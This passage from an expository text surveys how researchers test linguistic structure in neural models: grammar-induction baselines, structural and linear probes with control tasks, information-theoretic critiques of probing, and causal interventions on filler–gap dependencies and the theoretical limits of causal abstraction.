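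Next she compares the result with trivial structures, such as trees that always branch left, always branch right or branch at random. The table gives F1 scores from Yamaki and colleagues, with standard deviations over runs where they report them.

| | Always left | Always right | Neural PCFG (2019) | SN-PCFG | Hol-PCFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.7 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 59.7 ± 4.3 | 64.6 ± 0.4 |
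| Swedish | 8.4 | 30.4 | 17.0 ± 9.9 | 42.9 ± 4.7 | 44.6 ± 1.3 |
| Japanese | 29.4 | 9.8 | 29.2 ± 21.9 | 58.1 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 0.3 |
| Basque | 17.9 | 15.4 | 35.1 ± 2.0 | 37.2 ± 3.9 | 33.7 ± 1.6 |

In Swedish, the 2019 model did much worse than a rule that ignores the words. Agreement between restarts also needs a baseline. ST-Gumbel's agreement of 49.9 looks less impressive compared with the 32.6 for random trees.

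If the structure passes, the researcher fits the same model to artificial sentences from a grammar she wrote, so that a failure can't be due to linguists disagreeing about the right answer. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, did this with a network that compresses each sentence into one vector by merging neighbouring tokens. Their sentences had two to eight words and were often ambiguous, so they counted a tree as valid if the grammar could have produced it. The best trivial rule gave 42% valid trees. With identical data and settings, the network's share of valid trees ranged from 1% to 100% depending only on the seed, so a researcher who had trained one network could have reported either success or complete failure.

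Kemal and Lieck reduced this dependence on chance by keeping the one-third of runs whose trees agreed most often with those of the other runs. They combined the trees from these runs by voting on each phrase, then trained a new network on the results. On average, 93% of its trees were valid. They didn't use the correct trees to select runs, but they knew how the results scored when they decided how many runs to keep. The method also assumes that failed runs fail in different ways. RL-SPINN's runs all failed by producing left-branching trees, so a vote among them would have chosen left-branching trees.

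Some real data also have visible structure. Yamaki and colleagues fitted their grammar to Japanese emoticons such as (^_^), treating the brackets as ordinary characters, and it recovered 95% of the bracket pairs. SN-PCFG recovered 75%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a baseline that always branches left recovered 40%.

The last check uses Japanese, which puts verbs after their objects. In the table, a left-branching rule beats a right-branching one by about 20 points in Japanese, while the right-branching rule does better in English. Hol-PCFG scores 59.5 in Japanese with settings that Yamaki and colleagues had tuned on English, so a built-in preference for English-like trees can't explain its success. The 2019 model averaged no better than the left-branching rule and varied widely between runs. SN-PCFG and Hol-PCFG both score lowest in Basque among the languages shown. Hol-PCFG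 is the most accurate of the three grammars in English but the least accurate in Basque.

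## Reading linguistic structure out of a trained language model

Unlike a neural grammar, an ordinary language model doesn't produce trees. If it has learned some syntax, researchers have to look for it in the vectors it computes for each word, usually with a probe.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's word vectors distinguish parts of speech. She runs an annotated corpus through the model without changing its weights and saves each word's vector from one layer. She then trains a small classifier to predict a word's part of speech from that vector alone, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest such classifier, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest total. The word *blind* is an adjective in *love is blind* and a verb in *greed can blind love*, so the probe can label both correctly only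 if the model has added information about the surrounding words to the vector for *blind*.

A syntactic probe is much like a parser that takes vectors as input. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) remarks that the two differ mainly in the researcher's intent. People who build parsers want the highest score, whereas people who use probes want to learn about the vectors and so typically keep the probe small.

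### Distances that match a tree

The best-known probe for whole trees comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It uses dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe tests whether one linear map, a matrix B, can turn the network's vectors into points whose squared distances equal these tree distances:

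d(i, j)² = (B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ))ᵀ (B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ))

Here **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the vectors of two words in the same sentence. Training adjusts B to minimize the average gap between d(i, j)² and the tree distance over all pairs of words in the training sentences.

In *the old dog barked*, *the* and *old* depend on *dog*, and *dog* depends on *barked*. Suppose the network's vectors are (1, 0, 0, 4) for *the*, (0, 1, 0, 1) for *old*, (0, 0, 0, 2) for *dog* and (0, 0, 1, 5) for *barked*. The fourth number might encode something unrelated to syntax. A matrix B that drops the fourth number gives the last column of the table.

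| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| old, dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog, barked | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| the, old | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| the, barked | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| old, barked | 2 | 18 | 2 |

To turn distances into a tree, the researcher starts from any word and keeps linking in the unconnected word that is closest to one already in the tree. This recovers all three links from the distances after B, but only two from the distances before B, where it wrongly links *the* to *barked*. Linking each word to the next one also gets two right, so the probe needs to beat that baseline by a good margin.

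The distances are squared because ordinary distances can't reproduce even this small tree. *Dog* would have to lie halfway between *the* and *old*, and halfway between *the* and *barked*. That would put *old* and *barked* at the same point, although they are two links apart.

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Both were important models at the time. The table shows the percentage of correct links on *Wall Street Journal* sentences, as Hewitt (2024) reports in *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*.

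| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| An untrained recurrent layer on top of those vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

This hypothesis could easily have failed, because the same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence. B needed only 64 to 128 output dimensions, while ELMo and BERT-large vectors have 1,024, so a fairly small part of the space is enough to recover the trees.

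Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree. On BERT-large, it identified the top word in 89.4% of sentences. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances were designed to represent whether two words are linked, but not the type or direction of the link.

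Later studies extended the method to other languages and other theories of syntax. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), one probe recovered tree distances from a multilingual version of BERT in every language tested. A separate comparison used two ways of drawing dependency trees, which differ mainly in whether words such as prepositions and auxiliaries depend on content words or the reverse. In most languages, the probe did better with the scheme that puts content words on top. This doesn't show that the scheme is the better theory, because it tends to produce flatter trees, and shorter distances may be easier to predict.

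*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) says it is still unclear whether these probes find abstract syntax or rely on other cues, such as how far apart two words are in the sentence.

### Whether the probe did the work

The more basic worry about probes is that they learn from labelled examples. A probe that predicts parts of speech well may have learned them from those examples and used the model's vectors only to identify each word. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that memorized a label for each word would do well.

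Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure a probe's ability to memorize, which Hewitt describes in his dissertation. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that label wherever the word occurred. For example, *ran* might always be number 10. ELMo can't have learned these invented labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. They called predicting these labels a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

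| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the random labels, where it scores 92.8% on new sentences. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that ELMo encodes the random labels. The linear probe can also memorize a good deal, since it scores 71.2% on the same labels.

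A high control score shows that a probe could have memorized the real task, but it doesn't show that it did. This matters when a larger probe is clearly more accurate than a simpler one. When probes were tested on predicting which word each word depends on, a neural probe scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. The neural probe's extra accuracy may come from structure that the simpler probe can't reach or from memorization, and we can't tell which from selectivity.

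Another check is to probe an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang put a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. A linear probe on this layer scored 96.3% on parts of speech, only 0.9 points below ELMo's first trained layer. High accuracy on parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that ELMo learned to infer them from context. The trees are much better evidence, since an untrained network scored 59.8% and a trained one of the same size scored 77.0%.

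Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is to train a probe as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose we send the labels of 20,000 words to someone who already has the vectors. With 45 possible labels and no probe, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Once a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, each label takes about 0.15 bits. If every label takes the full 5.5 bits until the probe reaches that level, a probe that gets there after 1,000 words needs about 8,400 bits in total, while one that gets there after 10,000 words needs about 56,400, even though both end up equally accurate.

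Random labels take more bits to encode under this measure because the probe has to learn each new word's label separately, whereas it can learn a regular pattern in the vectors from few examples. Voita and Titov found the results more stable than ordinary probe scores. As Hewitt notes, the researcher still has to choose a type of probe, but the choice matters less.

### The sentence already contains the answer

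All these answers assume that we can separate what a representation contains from what a probe learns. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected that assumption. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. On this view, a researcher should therefore use the best probe she can train, however complex, and has no reason to penalize memorization, since knowing a language includes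 memorizing its words.

Their next step threatens probing as a whole. A network computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing data can lose information about a label but can't add any, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, someone with unlimited computing power could recover any sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the sentence's syntax as the sentence itself does, whether or not the network has learned any syntax. This means the results of a perfect probe would be evidence about the language but not about the network.

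Pimentel and colleagues also compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, across 11 languages. BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five languages. They gave a higher estimate for the type of dependency link in all 11, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

That 12% understates BERT's contribution. In English, the uncertainty about the link type was 4.48 bits. FastText reduced it to 1.00 bits and BERT to 0.45, so BERT removed over half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. Several of the part-of-speech gains were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. They conclude that researchers need a precise definition of how easily a probe can extract a property.

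Hewitt accepts the mathematics but denies that mutual information is what probing should measure. An encrypted document contains the same information as the original, but only the original is any use to a reader without the key. He argues that a language model does something similar to decryption, turning information that is present in the sentence into a form that simple functions can use. His measure is "usable information", a concept from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. The researcher first chooses a family of probes V, such as all linear ones, and then calculates

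I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in V can achieve with the representation, and H_V(T) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

A vector might contain two numbers, *s* and *v*, where *s* is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 otherwise, and *v* is defined the same way for the verb. All four combinations are equally common, and the label is whether the subject and verb agree. The two numbers determine the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of *s* and *v* is high for both (0, 0) and (1, 1) and low for the other two, so the best linear probe gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the usable information is 0. If the network adds a third number, *s* × *v*, then the weighted sum 1 − *s* − *v* + 2*sv* is 1 when the subject and verb agree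 and 0 when they don't. This raises the usable information to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

I think this is the right reply to the argument that probing is pointless, but it makes every result relative to V. For example, "the vectors encode agreement" becomes "a linear function can recover agreement from the vectors", and the researcher has to explain why linear functions matter. One reason, which Pimentel and colleagues also mention, is that simple probes may show whether later parts of the network could easily use the information.

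Hewitt's framework also improves comparisons with a baseline. A representation that encoded part of speech only where the word itself leaves it unclear would score worse than plain word vectors, even though it contains what they lack. Hewitt therefore trains one probe on the plain word vector and another on the word vector together with the representation, and subtracts the first score from the second. When he did this for ELMo, the first layer's lead over the second on broad parts of speech fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Much of the grammatical information that the second layer appeared to lose was evidently information about which word it was.

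### Grammatical or merely probable

Two studies from 2026 use probes to address disputes in linguistics. The first concerns whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from likely ones. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that this distinction is "entirely foreign" to the models, which learn to predict text that includes common mistakes. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tests whether the hidden representations contain the distinction even though the output probabilities don't clearly separate the two.

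The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using the model's vector at the end of the sentence. They then tested the probe on sentences that linguists had judged for acceptability, such as *The cats licked itself*. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for Llama-3.1-8B, one of six models. The last three rows give the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one, so guessing would give 0.5.

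| | Probability of the sentence, adjusted for length | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing between two nearly identical sentences | 0.78 | 0.84–0.85 |
| BLiMP, unmatched sentences | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The result could have counted against the hypothesis if a probe trained on crudely damaged sentences had been useless for detecting real grammatical errors, or if it had been sensitive to anything odd, including odd meanings. But on grammatical pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*, the probe was substantially worse than the model's own probabilities at identifying the more plausible sentence. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with those probabilities, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and test. The English probe transferred to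 other languages too. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.74 in Swedish, compared with 0.65 for probability, although probability did better on matched pairs in Dutch.

This is good evidence against the claim that nothing like grammaticality exists inside these models. But the comparison favours the probe, which learned from tens of thousands of examples labelled good or bad, while the sentence probabilities came straight from the model. The researchers supplied the distinction, and the probe found a direction in the vectors that matches it. Testing an untrained network or a control task would help show how much of the result depends on what the model learned. The probe also did worse than probability in all six models on matched pairs involving ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out a repeated word or phrase. It therefore seems to detect many kinds of error rather than grammaticality in general.

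### One *walk* or two

The other dispute is about how speakers store words. One view is that the verb *walk* combines a general representation of *walk* with a general representation of verbs. Usage-based linguists argue that people also store frequent combinations whole, even when those combinations are fully predictable from their parts. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of representation in six transformers with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

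They chose 78 English word forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. They averaged each word's vectors over its uses in each class, then split the average for word *i* in class *c* into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word contributes in either class, and β(c) is what the class contributes for every word. The remainder γ(i, c) is specific to the combination of word and class. If changing from noun to verb moved every word's vector by the same amount in the same direction, γ would be zero.

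In the final layer, γ made up about 10% to 25% of this structure for nouns and verbs, and 5% to 9% for subjects and objects. The word itself accounted for most of the rest. Houghton and colleagues then removed the difference between classes that is common to all words and trained a probe to distinguish the uses of each word. In the largest model trained on general text, the probe distinguished noun from verb uses with 94% accuracy and subject from object uses with 84%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 50% and 52%.

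The probe might have detected only the preceding words, since *a walk* and *to walk* provide obvious clues. Houghton and colleagues estimated that the preceding context could account for only 8% to 21% of γ in the final layer.

A more serious problem appeared in their control experiment. They trained small networks on artificial languages in which they could set γ to zero. When they did, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still represented a detectable γ in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Its median size was only about 0.6% of the structure in the widest networks, so it doesn't directly explain the 10% to 25% in the transformers. But transformers have many nonlinear layers, and nobody knows how large γ would be in a transformer trained on a language with no such combinations.

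The study could have found evidence against abstract representations, because the shared class effect might have been absent. It was much less likely to find evidence against whole-word storage, since a nonlinear network tends to produce some γ whatever the language is like. Data from real English also can't settle the question about fully predictable combinations, because a noun and a verb with the same form often differ in meaning in ways that word class doesn't predict. Checking whether γ is larger for more frequent combinations would be a sharper test of the usage-based view.

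### Recovering a property is not showing that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that a certain kind of function can recover a property from the model's vectors. With suitable baselines, it can also show that training made the property easier to recover. It doesn't show that the model relies on the property. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) distinguishes properties that occur in representations from those the model uses in its original task.

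A probe can recover information that a model doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe recovered parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained layer, which had never learned to predict anything and so had no task in which to use them. A trained model may likewise carry information that has no effect on its next word. To test whether the information has an effect, the researcher has to change the part of the representation that carries it and see whether the model's predictions change as her hypothesis implies.

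## Testing whether the model uses the structure

An intervention starts from two sentences that differ in only one respect. A full stop can follow *I know who the man liked*, because *who* is already the object of *liked*. In *I know that the man liked*, the verb still needs an object, such as *him*. Linguists call *who* the filler, the empty place after *liked* the gap, and the link between them a filler–gap dependency.

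Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a language model keeps a record of the filler until it reaches the gap. She runs the model on the sentence with *who* (the source) and saves the vector it computes for *man* at one layer. She then runs it on the sentence with *that* (the base), pauses at the same word and layer, overwrites part of the base vector with the same part of the source vector, and lets the model finish its computation. If the copied part carries the record and later layers use it, a full stop should become more probable and *him* less probable, even though the words of the base sentence haven't changed. If the probabilities stay the same, either the record is somewhere else or the model doesn't use it.

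### Copying a single direction

The difficult step is choosing which part to copy, because a network can spread one property over many of the numbers in a vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the choice from examples. In its one-dimensional form, it looks for a direction **a**, which is a vector of length 1, and replaces the base vector **b** with

**b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

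where **s** is the source vector. The products **s** · **a** and **b** · **a** measure how far each vector extends in direction **a**. The formula gives the base vector the source's value in that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

For example, let the base vector **b** be (2, 1), the source vector **s** be (1, 8) and the direction **a** be (0.6, 0.8). Then **s** · **a** is 7 and **b** · **a** is 2, so the intervention adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the base vector, which becomes (5, 5). The new vector has the source's component of 7 along **a** and keeps the base's component of 1 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6).

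To find **a**, the researcher freezes the model's weights and adjusts only this direction, so that the word that suits the source sentence becomes as probable as possible after the intervention. She then scores the direction on new sentence pairs. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a set of 29 linguistic tasks for comparing such methods, use a log odds-ratio:

odds score = log [ (p(y_b) / p(y_s)) × (p\*(y_s) / p\*(y_b)) ]

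Here y_b is the word that suits the base (*him*), y_s is the word that suits the source (the full stop), p is the probability given the base sentence before the intervention, and p\* is the probability after it. If the probability of *him* falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and that of the full stop rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the odds shift by a factor of 20 × 15 = 300, and the score is ln 300, about 5.7. A score of 0 means that the intervention had no effect on the odds.

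### One dependency or seven

Many syntactic theories hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share one kind of filler–gap dependency, although each also has its own peculiarities. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether language models use the same mechanism for seven of these constructions. The table shows one pair for each, with the next word in bold.

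| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after *know* | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Embedded question after *wonder* | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
| Direct question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
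| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and report mainly on the version with 1.4 billion parameters. Two larger versions gave similar results. They learned a separate direction for every layer and position from the filler to the verb. Each training set contained 200 template sentences and their partners, and each test used 400 new sentences. In one experiment they trained on six of the seven constructions and tested on all seven. In another they trained on one construction at a time. For each position, they kept the highest average score that any layer reached.

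Transfer to a new construction is weak evidence if the learned direction also affects many unrelated predictions, so the study included two controls. One was subject–verb agreement, which also links two separated words but has no gap. The other contrasted verbs like *ran*, which need no object, with verbs like *liked*. The choice is again between a full stop and *him*, but there is no filler, so a direction that merely promotes full stops would work here too.

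At every position in sentences with one clause, the learned directions had a significantly larger effect on the construction left out of training than on either control. The next table gives the average scores that the regression implies. "Animacy" refers to whether the filler is a person (*who*) or a thing (*what*).

| Test sentences | Direction copied at the filler | Direction copied at the verb |
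|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training, other animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, just before the model predicts the next word, a direction works almost as well on a new construction as on one it was fitted to, and the small difference isn't significant. At the filler, a direction has only half as much effect on a new construction. This would make sense if the model processes *who* and *the boy* differently at first and later represents them in a common way.

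Animacy has a larger effect than construction at both positions, which is surprising because it plays no part in the usual accounts of these dependencies. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to one in human speakers, who are more likely to reuse a sentence structure when they also reuse its words. The effect could also come from the pronouns in the sentence pairs. The alternative to a gap is usually *him* in the pairs with people and *it* in the pairs with things. A direction fitted to the pairs with people may partly work by suppressing *him*, which wouldn't help when the alternative is *it*. This should matter most at the verb, where the vector most directly affects the choice of word.

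The frequency of a construction also affects how well directions transfer. In a corpus of 16,622 English sentences, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations. Rare constructions tended to respond more to directions learned from other constructions, and directions learned from common constructions tended to work slightly better on other constructions. They infer that a model encounters common constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that it reuses those mechanisms for rarer ones.

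Two constructions don't fit this pattern. Directions learned from relative clauses transferred poorly, even though relative clauses are the most common construction, and directions learned from other constructions had little effect on topicalization, which is rare. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the others. For example, in their classification, topicalization is the only one of the seven whose filler is an ordinary phrase. They had predicted that similar constructions would share more, and a regression on four grammatical features supports this. But six types of construction, each with a different combination of features, are not many for separating the effect of frequency from that of similarity, let alone the effects of individual features.

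Filler–gap dependencies can also cross clauses, as in *I know who the nurse said that the man liked*. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked on such sentences as far as *nurse*, weakened from *said* onwards, and recovered by *liked*. The early success isn't informative, because nothing up to *nurse* shows that a second clause will follow. The recovery at *liked* suggests that part of the mechanism is the same in both kinds of sentence, but Boguraev and colleagues describe transfer across clauses as weak overall.

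The results mostly support theories that treat the seven constructions as one dependency. These theories predict that a direction learned from questions should also control clefts, and it does. A theory with an entirely separate rule for each construction would not predict that. But if the dependency were uniform, we would expect strong transfer across clauses and no effect of animacy, so the results fit better with a shared core plus details that depend on the construction and its words. Boguraev and colleagues note that transfer could be imperfect because the model has a noisy version of the human dependency, or because the dependency is less uniform in people than theories suggest. They say their findings don't show which explanation is right. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* takes a similar position on such work in general. It treats probing and causal interventions as more important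 than behavioural tests as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure, but denies that the models replace linguistic theories.

### The same direction in another language

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the method across languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026). They learned a direction from sentences in one language and tested it on the same phenomenon in another. The study covered 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and three phenomena: number agreement between subject and verb, gender agreement between a name and a later pronoun, and filler–gap dependencies in embedded questions. A typical filler–gap pair was *I know what she saw*, followed by a full stop, and *I know that she saw*, followed by *the*.

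For all three phenomena and in all four models, directions transferred to other languages significantly better than to the controls. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, as measured by a database of typological features. For filler–gap dependencies, each additional standard deviation of distance between two languages lowered the score by 0.5 at the filler, 0.8 at the subject and 1.0 at the verb. For the two kinds of agreement, the drop was between 0.3 and 0.6.

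The results for agreement cover more languages than the results for filler–gap dependencies, which Boguraev and colleagues tested only in English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. All seven are Indo-European languages that normally move question words to the front. Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which normally leave question words in place, appear only in the test of gender agreement. The study therefore can't show whether a model would use the same mechanism for a question with no visible gap.

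Another worry is that a direction might encode a translation instead of a syntactic relation. The model could represent *what* and Italian *cosa* alike because they mean the same thing. Boguraev and colleagues reply that translation alone would not produce more transfer between languages with similar syntax. But they found that languages with similar syntax share more cognates and more of the word pieces that the models take as input, so transfer based on vocabulary could follow the same pattern. Their finding that directions transfer between languages with different scripts is better evidence, since those languages share few word pieces.

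They also replaced the output words. For filler–gap dependencies in English, they tested *a* and a comma in place of *the* and a full stop. A direction that represents the gap should affect the new words too. For number agreement, transfer to new words was significantly stronger than to arbitrary ones. For filler–gap dependencies, it was stronger on average, but the difference was not significant at most positions. Boguraev and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small number of languages and to how they normalized the scores. They may be right, but the filler–gap result is still less secure than the result for number agreement.

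The frequency effect from the English study did not clearly reappear. In the one model whose training data are public, some languages were hubs that both provided and received a lot of transfer, and their syntax tended to be close to the group average. The amount of training text correlated only weakly with being a hub for number agreement (0.23) and filler–gap dependencies (0.20), but the correlation for gender agreement was 0.72. Each correlation is based on 7 to 13 languages, so an effect of training data remains possible.

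### If the map can be anything

All these experiments rely on causal abstraction, which specifies when a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm consists of variables and rules for computing each one from the others. A map links parts of the network's hidden states to those variables. The network implements the algorithm if changing the part linked to a variable always affects the output in the same way as changing that variable in the algorithm. In the filler–gap studies, the algorithm has one variable, whether a gap is due, and the map links it to one direction in the hidden states.

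Nothing in the definition requires such a simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's hidden state, a network implements every algorithm that solves its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of words are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state, at any layer.
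- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a neuron of its own, in an order that matches the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The second assumption matters most. If every input leaves a distinct hidden state, the state identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and put the value of each variable in its own slot. When the researcher changes a slot, the reverse map can select a hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The map then performs the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond a record of its input. This argument extends the one Pimentel and colleagues made about perfect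 probes to interventions, and Tiago Pimentel is an author of both papers.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They first trained small networks to take four inputs and answer yes if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. They then tested how often an intervention gave the output that a proposed algorithm predicts. With linear maps, accuracy dropped in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons apart there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, accuracy with the most complex maps still exceeded 80%.

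The other task is closer to ordinary language. In *Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to*, the next word should be *Juana*. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

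The experiments also show limits. For one matching-task algorithm, which copies the first input and computes everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to represent this algorithm. More importantly, when they tested a map for the name task on names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting.

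In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. That makes the linear map look like the better instrument. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and they point to evidence that networks encode some properties non-linearly. They call the choice a dilemma because a researcher may miss real structure if she allows only linear maps, but can find any structure she looks for if she allows every kind of map.

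### Control and explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the framework, which Geiger and Icard helped to develop. They accept the theorem and agree that a network implements an algorithm under a complicated map, in the minimal sense that someone with the map could use the algorithm's variables to control the network. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind is explanatory.

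They illustrate the difference with two circuits for the matching task. The first circuit checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. The second also checks the first pair but never uses the result, and instead computes its answer from all four inputs in one step. The two circuits always give the same answer. A researcher can nevertheless use a map to find the first circuit inside the second. If the answer is yes, either both pairs match or neither does, and if the answer is no, only one of them matches. The unused value and the final answer therefore determine whether the second pair matches, even though no part of the circuit computes this separately. However, to "change" whether the first pair matches in this circuit, the researcher has to replace the rule that computes the answer, rather than just alter a stored value.

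Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If she checks each pair and then compares the results, she should also solve it when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A map that depends on the details of the old inputs supports no such prediction. They think this partly justifies using linear maps, since later parts of a network can easily use information in that form. But they expect some systems to need other kinds of map.

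This response seems right, although it concedes a lot, because a successful intervention is no longer enough to establish how a network works. The argument now depends on whether the result generalizes. The English filler–gap study does fairly well by that standard. Its directions worked on constructions that weren't used to fit them, whereas Sutter and colleagues' map failed when only the names changed. The theorem also doesn't make the study's result trivial, because a single direction can't work out which sentence the model received and then run an algorithm on it.

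### When different mechanisms pass the same test

A simple map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Maxime Méloux and others found that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it. This is the identifiability problem again, with unlimited interventions in place of an unlimited corpus.

Even an intervention on a single direction can give a misleading result. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 after a filler and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in real sentences, but raising it would make the model predict a gap. The base vector is then (0, 0) and the source vector is (1, 0). Copying either number alone doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 in both vectors. But if **a** points halfway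 between the two axes, at about (0.71, 0.71), the formula produces (0.5, 0.5). The second number has risen, so the model predicts a gap, even though it never used either number to keep track of a filler.

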